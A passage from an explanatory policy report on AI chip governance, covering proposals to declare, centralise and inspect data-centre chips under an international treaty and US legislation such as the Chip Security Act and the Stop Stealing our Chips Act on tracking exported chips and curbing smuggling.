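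That condition applies to every plan of this kind. Engineers can add a processor to a chip in a declared data centre, or move the chip by lorry, but they can't do either to a chip they can't find. Scher and Thiergart therefore list tracking and centralising existing chips among the measures that governments need to begin early. Their report proposes starting with a count based on declarations and visits, then using cameras or secure chips to make sure that none of the counted chips leave.

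Consolidation also has political drawbacks. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors oversee chips that their armies or intelligence agencies might want to use. The treaty notes list it as an advantage that concentrated chips would be easier to destroy if a member persistently broke the rules. A government that doubts the treaty will last may see this as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

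The If Anyone Builds It notes also consider setting deadlines by size. States might have ten days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and longer for smaller ones. This would give inspectors time to expand, but the notes acknowledge that it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips. The notice period before an export control has the same weakness. It might be better to demand a full declaration from everyone on the first day and phase in only the moves and inspections. Owners could still lie, but they would have to do so before they knew which sites the inspectors would visit first.

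For the smallest stocks, the notes propose only that states make a reasonable effort to monitor sales and detect new clusters. They don't propose registering every loose chip, on the assumption that few will remain unaccounted for after the larger clusters have been catalogued. A growing trade in used chips would make that assumption less likely to hold. The notes cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for limiting an agreement to what inspectors can check. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

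### Chip-security laws in the United States

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help track exported chips. Companies would have six months from the law's enactment to add a location check to advanced chips subject to export controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would have to report diverted or altered chips, and officials would study whether to require further security features. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

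In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking tools.

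The Chip Security Act would now direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring checks that a customer still has the chips it bought, so it could reveal a shortage like the one at Megaspeed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

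If the requirement took effect in mid-2027, by the fleet formula it would cover 61% to 82% of the computing power of American chips abroad by mid-2029, depending on whether exports grew 1.5-fold or 2.3-fold a year. It would probably not cover chips already abroad, including those smuggled to China. It would probably not cover chips sold within the United States either, unless manufacturers found it simpler to put the same feature in every chip. It would not cover Huawei's chips, so an international agreement would need a similar rule for Chinese factories.

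At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. Nvidia and other companies had previously argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. Eastland reports the change in the same week that Nvidia's chief executive faced questions in the Senate about export controls. Because Fleet Intelligence is software, it could presumably also be an inexpensive way to retrofit chips that these customers already own. But it depends on customers who deal openly with Nvidia, and smugglers are unlikely to install it.

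Another bill could help find chips that are already missing. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act and sent it to the House. People whose information led to successful enforcement would receive 10% to 30% of the fines, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee who helped install undeclared servers in 2024 can report them even if the chips have no tracking feature.
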